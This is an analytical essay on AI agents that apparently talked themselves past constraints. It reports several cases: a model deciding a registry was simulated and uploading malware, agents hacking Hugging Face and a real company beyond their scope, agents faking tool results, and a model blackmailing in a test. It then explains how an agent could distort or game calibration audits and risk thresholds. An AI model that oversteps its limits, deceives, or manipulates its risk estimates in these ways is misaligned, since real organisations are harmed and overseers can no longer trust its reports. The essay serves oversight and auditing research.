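During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious software package to a public registry. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the registry was simulated, uploaded the package and never reconsidered. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

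Anthropic reports the main things the model saw and, in most cases, how it interpreted them. The last column gives an assessment of each as evidence.

| What the model saw | What it concluded | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Its connections relied on certificate authorities (bodies that vouch for a website's identity) that it didn't recognise | The setting was staged | Weak evidence for a simulation, since its memory of these bodies could be incomplete |
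| The systems gave the date as 2026 | The setting was staged | Almost nothing, since real clocks gave the same date |
| It needed an email account to register, a phone number to get the account, and money to get the number | Nothing reported | Good evidence for the real internet, since few test builders would go to this trouble |
| Automated scanners installed the package | They were scripted parts of the exercise | Some evidence for the real internet |

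Anthropic thinks the lengths the model went to would probably have told a human participant that this was no longer just an exercise.

An honest agent might still have thought a simulation more likely, but under a credence threshold that would not be enough to justify continuing. Suppose an agent starts out 99.9 percent sure that it is in a simulation, because its developer said so. It then meets two independent obstacles, each five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its credence that the target is real rises from 0.1 percent to about 2.4 percent. If the limit on that credence were 1 percent, the agent would have to stop, despite being nearly 98 percent sure that the target was fake. An agent that only picks the likelier answer would overlook the remaining risk.

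The order of events fits motivated reasoning. The model saw that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, found reasons to think it was somewhere else, and stopped looking once it had them. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office describes it as a model that "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion".

But the model may have been confused about the date. A language model's training data end some time before its release, so a real clock usually shows a later date than the data suggest, and a model with nothing to gain might find that just as suspicious. The prompt also gave the model a legitimate reason to lean towards believing it was in a simulation. Of these incidents, the one involving Mythos 5 is the most likely example of a convenient belief, but this isn't proven.

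Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. It eventually recognised in all four that the company was real, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which would have made the attack permitted.

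In those two runs the model correctly changed its belief about reality, but then formed a new belief about scope that permitted the same attack. The evidence for the new belief was poor. The model's only authority to attack anyone came from a prompt describing a simulation with no internet access, and it had just found out that this description was wrong. Anthropic mentions no attempt to check whether the company had agreed to take part. But the instructions named a company with the same name and set no limits on where to look, so the model may have honestly misread them.

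The other two runs are harder to classify because Anthropic's account of them is inconsistent. In describing the incident, Anthropic attributes the excuse to only two runs, but in its later analysis it says that whenever a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge. If the description is right, the other two runs may have been knowing violations. The transcripts might settle this, but Anthropic has withheld them to protect the organisations involved.

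### Agents that knew they were out of scope

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into an assigned target using one specified weakness. Early coverage suggested an innocent misunderstanding. For example, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models may not have considered the work cheating.

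A later investigation contradicts this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

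Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts on this point and found no agent that judged the attack to be an intended part of the task. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A few considered alerting a human, but none did, and one of them remarked that there was no user to tell.

The claim that the tasks were impossible seems to have been largely accurate, and not merely a convenient belief. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93 percent were among those 198.

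The agents' most important mistake was believing that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive a checker that didn't exist, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. If they had tended to believe whatever was convenient, they would more likely have assumed that the scoring was lax. Their error came from reading the paper that introduced the test, and seems to have been honest.

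The agents may have held something like a convenient belief about who could give permission. They developed customs for asking each other to hold off, and some treated the message board as an authority. One agent found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was allowed to see what they gave access to, because no one on the board had prohibited it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and obeyed when a fellow agent refused. So some agents checked whether an act was allowed, but they asked others who were breaking the same rules. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests from the board as instructions, and that OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in some settings.

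OpenAI attributes its agents' conduct to impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew agents away from their goal. This explanation doesn't require any false belief about permission. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, a model that had to recreate a hidden program copied it instead and was rewarded for the copy. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

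Most of the Hugging Face agents would have acted much the same under a rule based on how likely they thought an act was to be out of scope, because they already thought it was out of scope and went ahead. Better enforcement could reduce open violations, but it would also give agents more incentive to distort their beliefs, because the rule would then stop them.

Wijk and colleagues had six days and far more text than people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. This bias would tend to hide knowing violations, so it doesn't weaken the finding that there were many.

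### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

The third disclosure, AISI's *Incident Report*, can't be sorted the same way. It concerns a test in which the institute gave agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and, to the best of the institute's knowledge, did no real-world harm.

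Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the internet access was deliberate here, whereas in its own tests it was a mistake. The AISI agents therefore had less reason to assume that everything they reached was simulated, though they might still have thought a particular person or website was part of the exercise. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. The agents could therefore have honestly misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

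Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". Deception can be a sign that an agent knows it is doing something forbidden, but in a hacking exercise, deceiving the target may be part of the task. The counts of runs and actions fit an honest error, a convenient belief or a knowing violation equally well. Distinguishing between them would require comparing what each agent wrote about its target before it acted with what it had seen by then.

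### When agents say they are being tested

Believing it was in a simulation removed Mythos 5's reason to stop. In other settings, models tend to behave better when they believe they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) placed models in fictional companies where the models could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it said it was being tested.

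Claims of being in a test were much rarer in the runs with blackmail, which counts against a simple version of the belief-distortion hypothesis. If models distorted their beliefs to excuse blackmail, these claims should have been more common in those runs, since the executive wouldn't exist in a test. The likely reason is that a model that suspects a test of its ethics has a reason to behave well, while one that believes it is in a hacking exercise has a reason to hack. Depending on the task, the convenient belief could therefore be either that the model is being tested or that it isn't.

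The split also doesn't establish that the belief changed the behaviour. The researchers didn't assign the beliefs, and a model already inclined to refuse may have been more likely to remark that the situation looked artificial. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a more direct test, in which researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This is evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour, but the hypothesis about constraints is that what an agent wants to do affects what it believes.

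### Why the transcripts can't identify the cause

Even if investigators had every transcript and knew which beliefs were false, they couldn't tell whether an agent held a false belief *because* the belief made its actions seem permitted. Mythos 5 misread the date in a run where the misreading allowed it to continue. Nobody knows how it would have read the same date if the date hadn't affected whether it could continue.

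The way incidents are discovered also biases the evidence. Suppose that in each of 1,000 runs, an agent finds a machine that could be real or simulated. Half the machines are real, and the agent misjudges 5 percent of each kind, with no motive at all. It attacks 25 real machines, and any of these attacks may become a public incident. It also leaves 25 simulated machines alone, and those runs are recorded as failed exercises. Someone who studied only the incidents would find only mistakes that led to attacks. Anthropic's review looked for runs in which a model had reached the internet, so it was not designed to find cases where a model mistook a simulated machine for a real one.

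Counting both kinds of mistake would help, but it wouldn't be enough to show that an incentive had distorted the agent's beliefs. If an agent mistook 25 real machines for simulated ones and only five simulated machines for real ones, the instruction in its prompt to expect a simulation could explain the difference.

Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of belief. As in the laboratory studies of motivated reasoning, an agent may settle on an act first and write the justification afterwards. Transcripts can also contain false entries, and agents had faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, about 7 percent. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scoring program to read it.

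Reversing which belief permits the agent to act, as in the experiment outlined for risk estimates, could show why an agent concludes that it is in a simulation. In one version, the agent would be allowed to attack a machine only if it thought the machine was simulated. In the other, it would find a leaked password and need to warn the owner to complete its task, but would be allowed to do so only if it thought the owner was real. If unfamiliar certificates and a date in 2026 convinced the agent that it was in a simulation in the first version but not in the second, the permission would be the likely cause.

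## Auditing an agent's calibration where the constraint binds

Transcripts of single incidents can't settle whether an incentive distorted an agent's beliefs. An auditor can instead compare thousands of the agent's estimates with what happened, as people have long done with weather forecasters. This works well for rain, but it is harder for a credence threshold, where the auditor has to check estimates of an event that almost never happens, in the few cases where the agent gains from a low estimate.

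### How auditors measure calibration

Suppose an agent estimates the chance that each of 20 servers will fail this month. It gives ten of them a 20 percent chance, and four fail. It gives the other ten a 70 percent chance, and six fail.

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It averages the gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. With T forecasts, of which n_p state the probability p,

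ECE = Σ (n_p / T) × |observed frequency − p|, summed over p.

Here that is 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.2| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.7| = 0.15. When forecasts take many different values, auditors group similar values into bins and compare each bin's average forecast with its average outcome. An audit of a 1 percent limit needs much narrower bins near zero than the common ten equal bins, which put 0.9 percent and 5 percent together.

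The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. The 20 forecasts score 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. The score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap, 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.025. The refinement part is the score that would remain if the agent replaced each forecast with the observed frequency, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The refinement part falls as the agent gets better at telling servers that will fail from servers that won't. An agent that is very good at telling them apart can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident, which is why *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also reports ECE.

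If the true probability is p and the agent reports r, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

which is lowest when r = p. The Brier score is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as one that gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe.

The Brier score gives an agent little incentive to report small probabilities accurately. Reporting 0.01 instead of 0.05 worsens the expected score by only 0.04² = 0.0016, while the same change gained the server agent about 40 by letting it restart the cluster. A penalty would have to be 25,000 times the Brier score to cancel that gain. For a change from 0.011 to 0.01, it would have to be 40 million times the score. A logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, would need a smaller multiple for the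 larger change, but still about 970.

### Too few accidents to count

Suppose auditors watch 300 restarts and the agent never disables an off-switch. If the true rate were 1 percent, this would happen 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent of the time, so the auditors can be about 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 1 percent. For a limit of 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 clean restarts. They also can't just require a clean record, because an honest agent with a true rate of 0.9 percent has a 93 percent chance of accidentally disabling an off-switch at least once in 300 restarts.

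Extrapolation can make up for some of the missing data. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast rare behaviours for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. Auditors could use this method to predict how often an agent will propose a dangerous restart, provided they can identify which proposals are dangerous.

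Auditors often can't check an agent's estimates of how likely it is to interfere with shutdown, because they would have to know whether humans would otherwise have shut it down. If 5 percent of restarts disable the off-switch, and operators try to stop the agent after one restart in 100, they will discover the fault about once in 2,000 restarts. Auditors can fix this particular problem by testing the switch after every restart.

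No such drill exists for a misleading report that persuades an operator not to press the shutdown button. Auditors would have to compare operators who saw such reports with operators who didn't. If operators normally shut the agent down in 2 percent of cases, auditors would need roughly 2,300 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting that the reports halved that rate. Even then, they would know only the average effect, not whether the agent interfered in any particular case.

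Because of the threshold, auditors also have outcomes only for estimates below the limit, unless they carry out the forbidden restarts on a copy of the cluster.

### Averages hide the cases that matter

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 accident forecasts of 0.5 percent, and 990 of them are accurate. In the other ten, the true risk is 5 percent, high enough for the threshold to block a valuable restart, and the agent has distorted its own estimate down to 0.5 percent. The forecasts imply five accidents, and the true expectation is 5.45. Chance alone moves the count by two or three either way, so nobody could notice an excess of 0.45.

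Examining the ten binding cases separately helps, though ten are too few. The chance of at least one accident among them is 40 percent, compared with 5 percent if the forecasts were right. With 100 such cases, three or more accidents would occur 88 percent of the time at a true risk of 5 percent, but only 1.4 percent of the time at a true risk of 0.5 percent. Auditors can therefore catch gross distortion if they wait long enough. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a subtle distortion, such as an agent reporting 0.9 percent when the true risk is 1.1 percent, they would need the outcomes of about 15,000 binding cases.

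Auditors also have to find the cases where the constraint binds, which distortion hides. Once the agent has lowered its risk estimate to 0.5 percent, the limit no longer seems to affect its choice. Auditors should therefore look for cases in which the agent prefers a risky act and another estimate puts the risk above the limit. That estimate could come from the agent's own early draft or from a second forecaster.

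Auditors can detect pressure from the limit in an agent's estimates before any accident happens. Across many different restarts, honest estimates should fall just below 1 percent about as often as just above it. If 65 of the 100 estimates between 0.9 and 1.1 percent are below the limit, that is three standard deviations from an even split. Auditors should check that the pattern disappears when nothing depends on the limit, since a habit of rounding could also produce it. An agent that picks convenient scans and updates correctly on them would produce the same excess just below the limit, so this test can't distinguish selective inquiry from distortion.

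*Multicalibration* formalizes the idea that overall averages aren't enough by requiring forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination. The paper proves that for any collection of large groups, some predictor is approximately calibrated on all of them and is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. An auditor could make the binding cases one of the groups, but the result is for large groups, and the binding cases here are only 1 percent of the forecasts.

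*Decision calibration* groups forecasts by the action they lead to. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes it as requiring forecasts to be unbiased given the action that is best according to them. Under a threshold, the agent either goes ahead or stops. If the acts it permits itself have an average stated risk of 0.5 percent, then 0.5 percent of them should cause interference. This is close to what operators want, but the ten distorted forecasts all lead to "go ahead", where 990 honest ones again dilute their effect on the average. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), which introduced the condition, warns that it guarantees only the average loss, not the loss from individual decisions. An auditor therefore needs to check decision calibration within the cases where the constraint binds.

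Another approach is to measure how much miscalibration harms the decisions of someone who relies on the forecasts. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), a forecaster predicts 40 percent half the time and 60 percent the other half, when the true frequencies are 20 and 80 percent. If these are forecasts of rain, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance exceeds 50 percent makes the same choices as they would with the true frequencies. Someone who takes one above 30 percent also carries it on days when the true chance is only 20 percent. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a version of this measure for a single fixed decision, which suits a constraint that depends on a threshold.

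Suppose, as before, that a restart gains the operators 40 if it leaves the off-switch running and loses them 1,000 if it doesn't. At a true risk of 5 percent, each restart loses 12 on average, so the measure is 12 per case across the ten binding cases. Across all 1,000 forecasts it is zero, because the average true risk behind a forecast of 0.5 percent is 0.545 percent, and restarting is still the right choice at that risk.

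### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster can also have an excellent calibration record without knowing anything about the events. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature can defeat any fixed forecasting rule by making the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. But a forecaster who randomises can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does. It can do this by tracking which stated values have been too high or too low, and choosing at random between two neighbouring values with opposite errors.

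The server agent has an easier method if accidents are rare enough overall. Suppose 900 of 1,000 restarts carry a risk of 0.1 percent and the other 100 carry 8 percent, so the average is 0.89 percent. An agent that answers 0.89 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and can carry out all 1,000 restarts under the threshold, whereas an honest agent would have refused the 100 riskier ones. The refinement part of the Brier score worsens by only about 0.0006.

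Auditors may gain little from a cleverer test. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) reviews proofs that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, as long as the test rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Combining tests doesn't help much either. According to *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, a forecaster who knows an infinite list of calibration tests in advance can pass all of them at once.

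Olszewski and Sandroni then build a test that the forecaster can't manipulate in this way. The forecaster must state a complete theory in advance, with a probability for what follows every possible history, including those that never occur. The test is mainly of theoretical interest, but it suggests asking an agent about many situations it will never face.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking several forecasters against each other by requiring each to be calibrated given what the others predicted. If a second forecaster says 5 percent in cases where the agent says 0.5 percent, auditors look at those cases as a group and see who was right. An informed forecaster is sure to pass, while an uninformed one fails unless the truth belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense. I find this the most useful idea in the literature for auditing a threshold,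 because the disagreements also help locate the binding cases.

But the second forecaster has to make different mistakes from the first. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked three leading models to predict whether attempts at programming tasks would succeed. The three agreed in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

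### Audits that reward honest forecasts

Some audits give even an informed forecaster a reason to lie. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best score, or nearly the best, by reporting them. The paper finds that the standard calibration measures are all far from truthful.

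In their example, events come in threes. The first has a 50 percent chance of happening, the second certainly won't happen, and the third certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50, 0 and 100 percent, and chance in the uncertain events gives it a small calibration error. A strategic forecaster removes that error by misreporting the events whose outcomes it knows. If the uncertain event happens, it says 50 percent again for the event that can't happen. If the uncertain event doesn't happen, it says 50 percent for the event that must happen. Exactly half of its 50 percent forecasts then come true, so its calibration error is zero.

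A server agent could do the same. After three accidents in 100 restarts that it rated at 0.5 percent, it could rate the next 500 perfectly safe restarts at 0.5 percent too. The group would then contain three accidents in 600 restarts, which matches the stated 0.5 percent. Overstating these risks doesn't restrict the agent, because the threshold still permits every restart.

Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the temptation by calculating the error on a random subset of the forecasts, so the forecaster can't tell which past errors it needs to balance. Honesty is then optimal up to a constant factor. Proper scoring rules are perfectly truthful, but their scores don't approach zero for a calibrated forecaster, so auditors can't tell from a score alone whether an agent is calibrated. Combining proper rules can also remove this truthfulness. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*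 (2025) discusses a measure that takes the worst case over all proper scoring rules, under which honest forecasters can do much worse than strategic ones.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, solved the problem for forecasts that an agent makes all at once. Their measure draws a boundary at random between 0 and 1 and splits the forecasts into those below it and those above it. In each group it adds up the forecasts minus the outcomes and squares the total. It adds the two squares, divides by T², and averages over all possible boundaries. The expected result is

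(the same measure, with true probabilities in place of outcomes) + (1/T²) Σ p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecasts. The other term can't be negative and is zero for an honest forecaster, so no lie can improve the expected result.

Agents usually learn some outcomes before they make their next forecasts. In that setting, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no perfectly truthful measure can also distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. After a very unlucky run, an honest forecaster's record looks bad, and the forecaster can improve its score by misreporting later forecasts. But such runs are extremely rare, and Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which the relative advantage of lying shrinks almost exponentially as forecasts accumulate, which seems good enough for practical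 purposes.

All of these results assume that the forecaster's only incentive is its calibration score, but the server agent also has an incentive to get the restart. Distorting ten of 1,000 forecasts raises Hartline and colleagues' measure by only about 4 percent on average, far less than it varies by chance. A truthful measure keeps the audit from adding an incentive to lie, but it doesn't remove the one the threshold creates.

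### The stated credence and the one behind the act

An audit of stated probabilities is of little use if the agent acts on different ones. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number, read as a degree of belief, can predict everything a model says and does about a question. They used nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 answers, some probabilities and some decisions.

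A single number predicted the strongest models' answers well, and the probability those models gave when asked had over 90 percent of that number's predictive power. Smolin and Wilder also told the models to act only above a given probability. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following this instruction, while weaker models often used a different threshold when the same choice was presented as a bet. The thresholds tested were 33, 20, 10 and 5 percent, so the results don't show how well models would follow a threshold of 1 percent.

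In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for information that models use but don't report. They asked four models (two of them versions of GPT-5) for the probability that a patient had a medical condition, and in a separate conversation for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all of the model's information, the decision would not help predict who had the condition. For every model and every set of patients, the decisions did improve predictions beyond the stated probability, but only slightly for the strongest models. Knowing the decision reduced prediction error by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout.

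An auditor who asks in a fresh conversation may miss motivated reasoning, because it may exist only in the run that produced the act. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each start. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the models had written. An agent that reasons afresh until it gets a low answer can exploit this variation, which is another instance of the optimiser's curse. An auditor should copy the run as it stood just before the act and question the copy, then put the same question to fresh copies that have only the evidence. If the copied runs give lower estimates than the fresh ones mainly when a low estimate is useful, the reasoning in the runs is probably biased towards permitting the act.

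An auditor can also check whether the agent's answers to related questions are consistent. Suppose the agent puts the risk that a restart would disable the off-switch at 0.9 percent. When asked separately, it gives a 5 percent chance that the off-switch runs on the cluster and a 60 percent chance that a restart would disable it if it does. Those answers imply a risk of 3 percent, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such conflicts by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecasts. But models also give inconsistent answers when they have no motive to distort them. Yamin and colleagues found much larger inconsistencies of this kind in language models than in a simple statistical predictor. Inconsistencies are therefore a reason for suspicion only if they tend to favour the agent, and the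 check will miss an agent that has adjusted all three numbers to agree.

Staged cases are the best remedy for the shortage of accidents. Auditors can reuse the simulated clusters proposed for measuring shifts in credence, where the files support a known risk such as 1.1 percent. Knowing the correct risk lets them measure the agent's error directly, which they cannot do from whether a single accident occurred. If honest estimates scatter around the truth by half a percentage point, about 40 staged cases give an 80 percent chance of noticing an average shift from 1.1 to 0.9 percent, compared with the 15,000 cases needed when counting accidents. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tasks with known correct probabilities and stated payoffs, which also make it possible to distinguish a wrong belief from a failure to act on a right one. However,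 an agent may recognise a staged case and estimate more carefully there than in real work.

Researchers can also use probes to read a model's internal activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe on a forecasting model that was right only 70 percent of the time when it stated 93 percent confidence. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found probes better calibrated than stated confidence in three subject areas. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen 2.5 7B, the signal that predicts stated confidence is separate from the one that predicts accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal confidence signals drive Gemma 3 27B's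 decisions about whether to answer.

A probe doesn't directly measure what the model believes, though, because it learns from examples with known outcomes, and Yamin and colleagues point out that this brings in outside information. A probe can be more accurate than the model's statements because it has learned to correct them. Labelled examples of interference are also scarce, so a probe for this purpose would have to learn from staged cases. I would use one as an alarm. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends flagging an answer, abstaining or sampling again when stated confidence is far above the internal signal, and a server agent could wait for an operator in the same situation.

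None of these comparisons can rule out that a capable agent is deliberately misreporting its beliefs and acting consistently with the report. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own tests.

### How well calibrated current models are

On public events, language models now forecast respectably. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 on 300 questions from a prediction market. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions and are much better calibrated. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system built for forecasting, claims that it matches superforecasters, though this is its developers' own assessment. A larger comparison from September 2026, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), used 4,974 questions. The best language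 model working alone scored 0.095, a calibrated outside forecast scored 0.076, and combining the two sources gave 0.073. (Scores are comparable only within one set of questions, because some sets are easier.)

Models are much worse at forecasting their own success, which is closer to what a constrained agent has to do. Kaddour and colleagues had models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then had another copy of each model read the finished work and estimate the chance it was correct.

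| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Developers have since replaced these models, but the problem persists. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting, and all of them were overconfident. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

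The results of Kaddour and colleagues fit general optimism better than motivated reasoning. GPT rated its own work 23 points higher than other models' work, but Gemini preferred GPT's work to its own, and every model was overconfident about all the models' work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found agents overconfident, suggests that an agent committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. Even without that incentive, optimism is dangerous for an operator, because an agent that overrates its repairs may well underrate their risks.

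Simple corrections bring a model's average confidence closer to its actual success rate but do little else. Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. Fitting GPT's estimates to its actual results reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the corrected estimates still distinguished good work from bad only slightly better than chance. An agent corrected this way resembles the one that answers 0.89 percent for every restart. Training may do more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched its results. The agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A server agent trained this way might learn which kinds of restart are dangerous but still be unable to predict which restarts of a given kind will cause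 harm.

All of these tests use events that happen often, so operators can learn almost nothing from them about whether a stated risk of 0.9 percent is accurate. Anyone who relies on a threshold that low has to run their own audit.

### An audit protocol

The audit depends on records that the agent can't edit or leave incomplete, so software outside the agent should write them as the agent works.

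| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every risk estimate with its time, including drafts | Finding estimates that fell without new evidence |
| The value of each available act | Finding the binding cases |
| Files and scans the agent used, and cheap ones it skipped | Finding selective inquiry |
| Known faults in its tools, and when it learned of them | Finding errors it left uncorrected |
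| Each act, and a test of the off-switch afterwards | Counting real accidents |
| The version of the model, instructions, tools and notes | Knowing which results still apply |

Auditors should randomly mix staged cases near the limit into the agent's ordinary work, and pair each with a version in which the agent's estimate doesn't affect what it is allowed to do. The agent shouldn't know which cases are tests. Developers can reasonably train the agent on the cases it fails, but they must reserve other cases for measurement only. Otherwise, the agent may learn to pass the test without becoming better calibrated in the rest of its work.

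An agent's past record stops being good evidence when the agent changes. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 restarts without an accident, then causes five accidents in 100 restarts after an update. The combined rate is 0.16 percent, which looks excellent, but the current agent's rate is about 5 percent. Auditors should therefore start a new count and run fresh staged cases after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools, its risk script or the limit. An agent that keeps notes also changes as it learns, even if no one modifies it, so auditors should re-test it at regular intervals with its current notes loaded.

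When the audit finds that estimates are too low, neither the agent nor anyone whose results depend on the number of repairs should correct them. Auditors can have the estimates corrected before engineers look for the cause. If the agent's estimates in binding cases are a fifth of the true risk, for example, auditors can have the software that enforces the threshold multiply them by five that same day. A correction that loosens the rule can wait for stronger evidence and a second person's approval.

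A correction that tightens the rule must not require the agent's consent, because the agent would judge the correction by the estimate in dispute. A veto would also bias the rule even if every correction were sound. Suppose the agent estimates the risk of a restart at 3 percent, and over a year auditors make four corrections, two that double the estimate and two that halve it. With all four in force, the estimate is still 3 percent. If the agent can decline the two that double it, the estimate falls to 0.75 percent and the restart is allowed, even though the agent never made up a number.

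The agent may still know something the auditors don't, so it should be able to object and submit evidence while the correction is in force. If the auditors are wrong, the operators lose 40 for each restart the agent doesn't make. If the auditors are right, delaying the correction until the agent agrees might let a restart disable the switch the operators would need to stop the agent.
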